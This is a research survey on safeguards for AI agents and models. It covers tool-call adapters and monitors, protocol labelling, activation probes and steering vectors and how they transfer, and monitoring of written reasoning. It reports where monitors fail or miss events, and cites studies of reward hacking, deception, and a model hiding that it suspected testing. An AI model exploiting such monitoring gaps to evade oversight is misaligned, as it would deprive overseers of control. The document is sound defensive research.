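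Wang and colleagues criticise GuardAgent, an earlier system that uses a language model to write safety checks as code, because developers must implement the system by hand for each agent. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *AgentGuard* that AgentSpec's users have to write a substantial amount of code to detect each kind of violation.

An outside test gives better evidence of how AgentSpec carries over. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran AgentSpec's rule interpreter on 300 constructed cases, using an adapter that AgentSpec's designers had not written. Many of the cases involved private data passing from one app or tool to another. When the interpreter received only the action about to happen, it blocked none of the 172 actions it should have blocked. When it also received the earlier actions in the session, with the same rules, it blocked 162 of them,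 along with 11 of the 128 safe ones. The interpreter therefore worked with an outside adapter, but only when that adapter supplied the session's history.

Frameworks also change over time. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that LangChain had reached version 1.5.0 by October 2026. LangChain's documentation describes an official way to add a review step, the OpenAI Agents SDK can pause for approval, and LangGraph can interrupt a run and save its state. These features are a more stable basis for enforcement than a function inside the framework's loop, which the framework's developers may rewrite. Adapters are still necessary because the features differ between frameworks.

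### What an adapter can hold back

Ferrando's monitoring software, AgenticRV (October 2026), separates adapters from monitors. Adapters translate an agent's events into a common format, and each monitor receives only the parts it needs. This lets an engineer replace a monitor without rewriting the connection to the agent.

Ferrando wrote adapters for LangGraph, which runs an agent as a graph of steps, and for two standard protocols. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to access tools and data from different suppliers, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to hand tasks to one another.

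| Connection | Operations it can hold back | Events it can only observe |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The start of a run, explicit changes to stored state, guarded tool calls | Individual steps, the route through the graph, model calls, retries |
| MCP | Opening a session, tool calls, reading a resource | Results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | Outgoing messages, task requests, requests to cancel a task | Status updates, completed work, failures at the other end |

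An adapter can hold back some operations until the monitors reach their verdicts, but only if the developer sends those operations through AgenticRV's wrapper and, for the two protocols, sets the wrapper to intercept. An adapter can also miss events entirely. In Ferrando's demonstration with a real language model, the agent called the model through a plain web request, so the LangGraph adapter recorded no model calls.

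In one test, a LangGraph workflow made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked that approvals and backups were recent enough, and another checked the destination and contents of reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe ones. Ferrando's test with incident reports, described earlier, used approvals from LangGraph and reports sent through MCP, so it also showed monitors working across two adapters. In a smaller A2A test, the adapter forwarded one message and stopped another before it left.

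These tests used real protocol software, but with scripted requests and no remote service. They are evidence that the connections work, but little evidence of how often the monitors would catch mistakes by an agent doing varied work.

Ferrando also reports the work needed to support a new application, a workflow that responds to technical incidents. The LangGraph adapter needed no changes, but he still had to guard six functions, select 17 data fields, and write about 150 lines of code to interpret the events and connect the timing monitor. That is a modest amount of code, but writing it requires knowing what counts as a valid approval in that workflow.

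AgentGuard has adapters for LangChain, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Luo and colleagues estimate that connecting an agent takes about ten lines of code. The adapter sends each tool call to a central server, which applies rules, consults a language model or asks a person, and then allows or denies the call. In principle, AgentGuard therefore works with more frameworks than AgentSpec or AgenticRV, but Luo and colleagues report no experiments. Their ten-line estimate also covers only the connection. The rules can refer to an agent's trust level or a tool's attributes, which somebody has to define for each organisation.

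Even a good adapter cannot add a capability that the agent framework doesn't support. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) connected the same decision program to three agent systems without changing their code. The program could block tool calls in DeepSeek Harness. In OpenCode, the hook used in the study could only record the program's findings. OpenClaw could support blocking, but only with further integration work to make each call wait for a decision. An administrator who installed the program on all three systems would therefore be able to enforce its rules on only some of the agents.

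*GENESIS* (2026), which describes agents for research on mobile networks, likewise treats hooks as less portable than the agents' instructions and skills. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes the sensible response of publishing a table that lists frameworks and where enforcement is impossible in them. A general claim that a tool is compatible with a framework does not give a buyer that information.

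### Shared rules for a group of agents

A monitor that watches only one agent cannot detect some violations. Suppose an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it into a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step is ordinary, but together they send private data outside the company.

Chen and colleagues' OpenAgentFlow converts screen actions, tool calls and other requests into one kind of record, which includes the agent, session, target and content. A single checker examines each record before the action takes effect. If a contacts tool returns a phone number and the same number later appears in an email, the checker can connect the two even if a different agent wrote the email. An administrator can add a rule centrally without changing the agents. A new kind of interface still needs its own hook and its own code to produce the records.

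On 1,220 recorded decisions from AgentDojo, OpenAgentFlow was right 97.62 per cent of the time and interfered with 1.96 per cent of safe actions. When the same language model judged every action directly, it was right 91.48 per cent of the time and interfered with 11.41 per cent of safe actions. OpenAgentFlow improved substantially on this by organising the checks better.

OpenAgentFlow performed less well when agents operated an Android emulator. Across 98 runs, it blocked 82.50 per cent of the harmful actions and 3.45 per cent of the harmless ones. The evidence on groups of agents comes mainly from constructed cases, including three longer chains with 14 steps in total. The method also depends on recognising a value when it reappears, so it can miss a phone number that an agent has spelled out in words.

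### Will standard protocols solve the problem?

One argument for standard protocols is that they reduce the number of adapters needed. Connecting five enforcement techniques separately to ten frameworks takes 50 adapters. If they all support one protocol, 15 connections are enough, one for each technique and one for each framework. AgenticRV's MCP adapter gives this argument some support, because it can hold back a call to any tool that the agent reaches through the wrapped connection.

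Suppliers also follow MCP's message format well. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found no fatal errors in how they describe their inputs. MCP also lets a supplier label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside services. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the software running an agent ask the user before any destructive call, and notes that the software may approve read-only calls automatically. If every supplier labelled its tools accurately, this rule would work on all of them.

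The main objection is that the protocols standardise the format of a message but not its meaning. A checker can find the tool's name and arguments in any MCP request, but it may have no reliable way to determine what the call will do. Labels describing a tool's effects are optional, and nobody enforces their accuracy. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 MCP tools and found that only 12.9 per cent carried a meaningful label indicating whether they were destructive.

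That figure makes the labelling look worse than it is, because a tool labelled read-only does not need another label saying whether it is destructive. The share of tools with no labels at all is a better measure. It was 26.0 per cent overall, and 47.2 per cent excluding one publisher that supplied nearly half the tools. Suppliers could compensate for missing labels by asking for confirmation themselves, but *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that about nine in ten destructive tools have no confirmation step on the supplier's side.

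Even accurate labels would leave out much of the information needed to enforce a safety rule. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls are valid and succeed, but the total is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel and then finds that the flight is non-refundable. MCP has no label for whether a booking can be undone, or whether the supplier could hold it while the agent works out the total.

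Future versions of the protocol could add this information, and Trofimov and Novikov recommend that tools declare such properties in a standard form. This would prevent the mistake with the flight if suppliers' declarations were accurate. It would not settle which Bob the user meant, because the tool's supplier does not know. Protocols will therefore probably remove much of the work of attaching a technique to an agent, but the missing facts will often have to come from the user or the organisation that runs the agent.

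### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard, as a person does. Their actions may specify only a click at a pair of coordinates, which isn't enough information to apply a rule about deleting files. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes software that finds the button or other element at those coordinates, then checks whether the agent is allowed to use it.

The label "OK" does not show what a button will do. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) addresses this by tracing buttons to the code that runs when someone presses them. This can identify a button's effect precisely, but it requires access to the application's code, which outsiders seldom have for commercial programs or websites.

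Many of these agents can also use commands and tools, so they have several ways to do the same thing. An agent could give someone access to a code repository through a dialog box, a typed command or an MCP tool. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines 12 kinds of effect on five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. An engineer has to translate the actions on each route into common terms before one rule can cover them all. Zhu and Wang also require a new approval if the agent switches route, because a command may have different default settings from the dialog box that the user approved. Their guarantee covers only the listed routes.

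### Agents that act by writing programs

AgentSpec's rules for code check a program's text for dangerous commands. But an agent can write a script in one step and run it in another, and the request to run it may contain only the script's name. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that the agent must run tests before it commits code to a project. A checker on tool calls will miss a commit inside a script the agent wrote earlier.

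ActPlane moves enforcement into the operating system's kernel, where it can detect program launches, file openings and network connections, whichever tool caused them. It resolved two to three times as many violations as the alternatives in a benchmark, and slowed agents by 1.9 per cent. Installing it requires privileged access to the computer.

The operating system can monitor a wide range of an agent's actions but has little information about their purpose. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 software projects. About 45 per cent concerned events that ActPlane can enforce rules on. Another 38 per cent depended on the contents of files, which ActPlane does not inspect, and the remaining 17 per cent concerned matters such as explaining a change before making it. Many rules also needed interpretation. For example, "Run the full test suite" means a different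 command in each project, so ActPlane lets the agent turn such instructions into exact rules. This helps when the agent later forgets an instruction, but an agent that misunderstands the instruction will write the wrong rule.

### Agents run by someone else

When another organisation runs an agent, a customer can check what goes to the agent and what comes back. Ferrando's A2A adapter can refuse to send a task and read the status updates, but it cannot control the remote agent's tool calls. ActPlane does not help either, because the agent runs on someone else's computer.

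Suppose a company's agent asks a supplier's agent to order parts for no more than 1,000 dollars. The company can check that the request includes the limit, but if the supplier's agent ignores it, the company finds out from the confirmation, after the order has been placed. To prevent this, the company must rely on the supplier's enforcement or set the limit somewhere it controls, for example by paying with a card that declines anything over 1,000 dollars.

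## Experiments on methods that read a model's activations

A company that runs a language model on its own computers can check the model's activations as well as its text and tool calls. A probe reads those activations, and a steering vector changes them. Both can work well on the model they were made for but are harder to transfer to another. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that successful transfer depends largely on how closely the two models are related.

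### Building a probe and a steering vector

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words. One prompt asks how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program, and its counterpart asks how to kill a person. For each prompt, the software recorded the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The result is a list of numbers, *x*, with 4,096 entries for the model Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a classifier, then found a weight for each entry and an offset *b*, so that the score

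*w*·*x* + *b* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

tends to be positive for unsafe prompts and negative for safe ones.

Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites a probe for high-stakes conversations that performs about as well as language models trained as monitors, with up to a million times less computation. Probes also don't need written reasoning, so they might work on models with latent reasoning.

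Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe with a high AUROC can still block harmless answers or let harmful ones through if the threshold for blocking is badly set.

To make a steering vector for deception, Bajwa and Poesio gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same unfinished true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive. They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted:

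*v* = *μ*(deceptive) − *μ*(honest).

While the model runs, software adds a multiple of *v* to its activations at chosen layers. Adding *v* once moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. A safety engineer would subtract *v* to push the model toward honesty.

The best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best for changing it. For deception and high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected better and the difference of averages steered better. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the reverse was true. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. These results all come from a single model, so even within one model an engineer has to choose the method and layer separately for each behaviour.

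Steering alters every answer unless it is applied selectively. *Legible Failures* (2026) combines steering with a probe to correct a model that has mixed up which fact in its prompt belongs to which item. The probe reads which answer the model's activations support, and the software adds a correction only if the model's output differs from that answer. This raised accuracy on all eight models tested.

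### Why a copied probe fails

The most obvious obstacle to reusing a probe on another model is that the number of activations can differ. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so a probe built for the first has no weights for 1,024 of the second's activations. The appropriate layer can also differ. For the same task, Tsatsos chose layers 17 and 18 in two smaller models and layers 40 and 43 in two larger ones.

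Two models with the same width and depth can still have different coordinates, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties a particular position in the list of activations to a particular meaning.

Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and the second is 1 for formal writing and −1 for casual writing. A probe with *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = 0 reads only the first activation, so it always identifies harmful prompts correctly. A second model holds the same information, but its coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, so (*x*₁, *x*₂) becomes (−*x*₂, *x*₁).

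| Prompt | First model | Probe's score | Second model | Same probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, formal | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| Harmful, casual | (1, −1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Harmless, formal | (−1, 1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Harmless, casual | (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 |

On the second model, the probe flags casual writing, and its AUROC for harm is 0.5. The second model still encodes harm, so every score is correct again if an engineer rotates each point back before applying the probe or changes the probe's weights to (0, 1). A steering vector fails in the same way. The vector from harmless to harmful is (2, 0) in the first model, but subtracting it in the second model changes only formality.

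Two models can even give identical answers and need different probes. Let *h* be a model's final activations and *U* the matrix that turns them into output scores, *Uh*. Take any invertible matrix *M*, replace *h* with *Mh*, and replace *U* with *UM*⁻¹. The output is unchanged, since

*UM*⁻¹*Mh* = *Uh*,

but a probe that used to compute *w*·*h* now computes *w*·*Mh*. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove the converse under standard conditions, including that the final layers have the same width. If two models always produce the same output scores, exactly one such matrix *M* connects their final activations. A working probe for the second model must therefore exist, and anyone who knows *M* can calculate it from the first. Real models only roughly agree in their outputs, and this proof covers only the last layer, so in practice researchers have to estimate the connection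 from data.

### From Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor tested whether probes trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, would work on Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. They trained 11 probes on Qwen, for five main concepts and six categories of harm. Together, these probes read at most 11 directions in Qwen's activations, so the researchers did not have to translate everything that Mistral computes. They ran both models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a linear map from Mistral's activations to those directions. They then applied the probes to Mistral through the map, using labelled examples only to check the results.

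| Concept | AUROC on Qwen-7B | After the move to Qwen-14B | After the move to Mistral-7B | Control with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.955 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Scores on Mistral range from 0.67 for jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a model out of its safeguards, to 0.97 for sentiment. This is impressive for a transfer without any labels, but sentiment is not a safety property, and a safety team would probably want the jailbreaking probe most. At that probe's score of 0.669, a harmless prompt outscores a jailbreak in about one comparison in three. Lee and Kondor describe the result as partial portability and recommend further validation before anyone deploys a transferred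 probe.

They also used the probes to choose one of eight answers that a model wrote for each of 461 prompts. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5 to 19.8 per cent on Qwen-3B and from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent on Mistral. With the probes in use, the models refused 5 to 6 per cent of harmless prompts.

An operator who moves a probe to another model without labels cannot be sure it works. Lee and Kondor moved a probe for privacy violations that had not been used to fit the map. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 with the narrow map and 0.929 with a map of the full activations. They still favour the narrow map because it comes with a warning about concepts outside its range. By their count, 5 of 21 concepts moved successfully through the full map without any warning that the map might not cover them. They call these silent failures, although the probes worked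 on the labelled test, which an operator without labels could not have known.

### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos studied an easier and more common case, moving a probe from a base model, which is trained on a large body of text, to successors trained from it. These successors include chat models and models trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, a process known as distillation. They keep the base model's width and layers, so a probe trained on the base model can at least be run on them.

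Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, then applied it unchanged to one chat successor and one distilled successor of that model. Every test used a type of prompt that was absent from the probe's training data. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models. They changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models.

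This happened even though the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the example with two activations, a rotation of 30 degrees instead of 90 gives the four prompts scores of 0.37, 1.37, −1.37 and −0.37 on the old probe, so the two harmful ones still score positive. If rotation were the only change and the two classes formed equal round clouds, a rotation of 30 to 35 degrees would preserve 82 to 86 per cent of the separation between them. The real probes preserved more, 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores.

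Developers who update one family of models can therefore probably reuse a probe for a while if they test it. The study covered only Qwen and Llama models and one distillation recipe. In earlier work that Tsatsos cites, MacDiarmid and colleagues built models with hidden harmful goals and found that a detection direction carried over between models that shared a base model but not between models with different ones.

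### Learning a map for each pair of models

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the activations in all of one model's layers from those in all of another's, using activations from both models on about a thousand conversations. The network can combine several layers to reconstruct one, so it doesn't assume that each layer has a single counterpart in the other model. They trained a separate network for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

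In the probe experiment, a probe detected when one model was about to answer a trivia question wrongly. The researchers mapped a second model's activations into the first model's coordinates and applied the probe there. The average AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on which model was larger. The other compared methods reached at most 0.66, but even the higher score is too low to rely on for blocking answers. The averages do not show how much of the shortfall came from errors in the map and how much from the difficulty of detecting wrong answers.

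The three experiments used different tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. The experiments do show what an engineer needs before starting.

| Move | What it requires | AUROC after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B (Lee and Kondor) | Activations from both models on the same unlabelled texts, and a varied set of probes | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Base model to successor (Tsatsos) | Activations from the successor, with the same width and layers as the base model | 0.87 to 0.94 on XSTest |
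| Between 42 pairs of models (Sudakov and colleagues) | Activations from every layer of both models on the same prompts, and a trained map for each pair | 0.66 to 0.69 |

Every experiment in the table requires activations from the new model. An engineer who has those and a few hundred labelled examples could train a new probe instead. Tsatsos did this for comparison and got AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.96. Transfer mainly saves the work of labelling, and it doesn't help an outsider who cannot read the new model's activations.

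### New kinds of input to the same model

Probes can also fail even when the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers working on Google's main language model found that existing probes performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in training. Their new probe designs handled the longer inputs, but good results under other changes, such as conversations with several turns, also required more varied training data.

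A probe may learn something that merely accompanies harm in its training examples. According to Tsatsos's summary, *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical phrasing, that simple word counts did just as well, and that both failed on new kinds of prompts. Bajwa and Poesio report that earlier probes for true statements similarly failed when researchers added negations.

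Tsatsos found a milder version of the problem. On XSTest, the probes beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other researchers, the base models' probes scored 0.67 to 0.84, and their lead shrank to 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, they flagged 59 to 81 per cent of toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The distilled models' probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent of these harmless prompts.

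The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. A company that bought a probe with a recommended threshold would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold on its own traffic. This would require labelled examples, including the ones that transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

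Other results are more encouraging. *Legible Failures* reports that in six models, a probe trained once still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, without retraining, after separate changes to the vocabulary, the surrounding text and the amount of distracting material. These were controlled changes made one at a time, but real traffic varies in many ways at once. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. According to Tsatsos, Goodfire's probes learned from synthetic examples and still worked in test environments outside their training data, though always on the same model.

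The results may be mixed because the probes learned different features. Carefully matched examples make a probe less likely to learn the wrong feature, but nobody can tell from the weights alone which feature it has learned, so it has to be tested on each new kind of input.

### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that pairing them with a language model instructed to judge the content gave the best accuracy for the computing cost. The false alarms in Tsatsos's experiment show why a second check is useful. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a probe catches 70 per cent of those while flagging 3 per cent of ordinary requests, the worst rate that Tsatsos measured on everyday instructions. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 70 harmful ones and about 3,000 harmless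 ones. The slower language model could then check only those 3,070 or so.

Google's deployment shows that probes can run at scale, but they are not yet routine. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists three obstacles to wide adoption. Accurate detection is hard in computer security because legitimate defence and prohibited attack can look alike. A monitor must also locate the harm within a long output, and scoring every token is practical only if the probe is part of the software that runs the model. The researchers replaced the usual linear probe with a small network that reads activations in sequence. They trained it on long records of agents at work, including records from deployment, and few outsiders would have such data.

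*Undercurrent* (2026) presents a tool for the third obstacle. Software that serves a model to many customers processes pieces of their requests in one batch, and the batch changes from step to step. A probe that reads the wrong row of activations scores the wrong request. *Undercurrent* tracks which activations belong to which request, and has adapters for two programs that run models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Probes therefore depend on the serving software as well as on the model, and an operator who uses a different program needs another adapter.

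The tool in *Undercurrent* can run a probe in line, where it can stop an answer partway through, or alongside the model, where it can only observe. The operator can also choose whether generation continues if a probe fails or takes too long. The same two choices determine whether a check on tool calls prevents anything. *Undercurrent* supplies no trained probes, so users must supply their own.

Some tools that read activations are built for a single model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used while auditing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One copy of the model learns to describe activations in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested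 but did not say so. It is used for investigation rather than enforcement, and building one requires the target model's weights and enough computing power to train two copies of that model.

### Who has access to the activations

Customers of closed models, such as Claude or Gemini, cannot install a probe or a steering vector and have to rely on what the developer installs. Sudakov and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which can be used only on open models or by a closed model's provider.

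A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has all the access that these methods need. However, anyone who runs such a model can also remove the methods. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that further training removes enforcement inside the model, while controls on outside platforms can persist.

Outside assessors have gained more access to models than customers have. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, use their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this access included the models' raw written reasoning, but a probe needs the activations that produced that reasoning.

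In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The report doesn't mention weights or activations. In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff used a tool that reads activations, so my guess is that METR's access could include something similar.

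Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including information about its models' architectures. This could affect what METR can publish about probes, because a useful description of a probe may have to include which layer it reads and how wide that layer is. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

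OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The terms differ between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months under "scoped rules of access", partly to find out whether reasoning about subverting safeguards would be detectable.

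None of these overviews promises access to weights or activations. Some access to internals is plausible because Goodfire is involved and its reward-hacking probes depend on it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

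Even with full access to activations during an assessment, an assessor could not enforce anything afterwards. Assessors could test a developer's probe or build a better one, but only the developer can put it into the software that serves customers. Developers could let outsiders use probes in that software without releasing the model's weights. For example, a developer could train a probe on labelled examples from a hospital and report the probe's score with each answer. The hospital could then hold back any answer that scored above a threshold it chose, although the developer would have to retrain or recheck the probe whenever it replaced the model.

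## Experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is easier to transfer between models than a probe, because two models can write in the same language even when their activations have little in common. The monitor is usually another language model instructed to look for certain kinds of misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one to check OpenAI's o3-mini for reward hacking during programming tasks. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs, and that even GPT-4o, a weaker model, could serve as the monitor. OpenAI counts this kind of monitoring as one of several layers of protection for its agents, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and code review.

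Monitoring depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. Standard language models have to do this on hard problems because of their architecture, but some newer designs do not have to.

### Why standard models reason in text

A standard language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that produces one token at a time. For each new token, activations pass up through the stack once. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

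Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, each step needs the result of the previous one, and each takes six layers. A model with 60 layers can do ten steps in a pass, so it needs at least five passes and has to carry intermediate results through text at least four times. If the steps were independent, the model might do them all in parallel in one pass and write only the answer.

This argument comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes the argument and connects it to complexity theory. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve quickly in many successive steps, including planning under uncertainty, can't be solved in a few parallel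 steps. These results describe what happens as problems grow, so a developer can't use them to predict which tasks will require a particular model to write out its reasoning.

The architecture explains why the model must write something, but people can understand what it writes because of its training. A language model first learns to predict human text, so the words in its reasoning start out with roughly their ordinary meaning. Later training can weaken that connection.

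### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can perform without passing through readable text. To calculate it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the computation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, mark the points where readable text appears, and find the longest path that avoids those points. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and their sums then added together. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of only 12, so making a model wider adds little depth compared with adding layers.

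The same calculation can often be arranged in several ways, and the true depth is that of the shallowest arrangement of a reasonable size. Nobody knows how to find that in general, so researchers report upper bounds. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

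where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of activations per token at each layer, *S* the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 4,096 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82.

| Model | Layers between readable tokens | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 60 | 4,920 |
| 120 layers | 120 | 9,840 |
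| 60 layers, looped twice for each token | 120 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, looped eight times for each token | 480 | 39,360 |
| 60 layers, 100 steps of latent reasoning | 6,000 | 492,000 |

The first model's opaque depth stays the same even if it writes 1,000 tokens, because the count restarts at each readable token. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Two loops of 60 layers have the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so we can infer little about how much unwritten reasoning a model can do just from knowing that it is looped.

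Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and that the figure has grown slowly for years. They count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-made material and still uses it as that kind of material. Reasoning that became garbled during later training still counts as readable. This definition lets a developer calculate the depth before training, but it also means that a low figure limits hidden reasoning without guaranteeing that the visible reasoning is useful to a monitor.

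### Looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether extra loops make written reasoning less informative. The researchers used Ouro, a small family of models from ByteDance that lets the user change the number of loops without retraining. The larger of the two models has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so activations pass through 192 layers for each token. The researchers also ran both models with six and eight loops.

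Each of the eight tasks had questions in two versions, one with a cue, such as the correct answer presented as the user's guess. Another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether the model had relied on the cue. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in two of four attempts without the cue and in all four with it. At least half of the correct answers given with the cue must then be due to it. If the monitor flags one of those four answers, the score is the share flagged (0.25) divided by the minimum share due to the cue (0.5), or 50 per cent.

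When the prompt told the smaller model to leave the cue out of its reasoning, going from four loops to eight lowered its score from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks barely changed. Changes in the models' accuracy did not account for the falls. The fall on logic is the largest but also the least certain, because the logic set has only 50 questions and the comparison kept only those on which the cue helped at every loop count.

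Wang and colleagues then compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. This comparison is less controlled because the models also differ in their training data and methods. The two results suggest that depth can matter for some tasks, but that looping itself may not. The researchers could test only small looped models, and only Ouro had both adjustable loops and strong enough reasoning for the main experiment.

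The public debate centres on a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped design and that OpenAI said it had limited how far the model uses it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because models in general had hardly become deeper since GPT-4.

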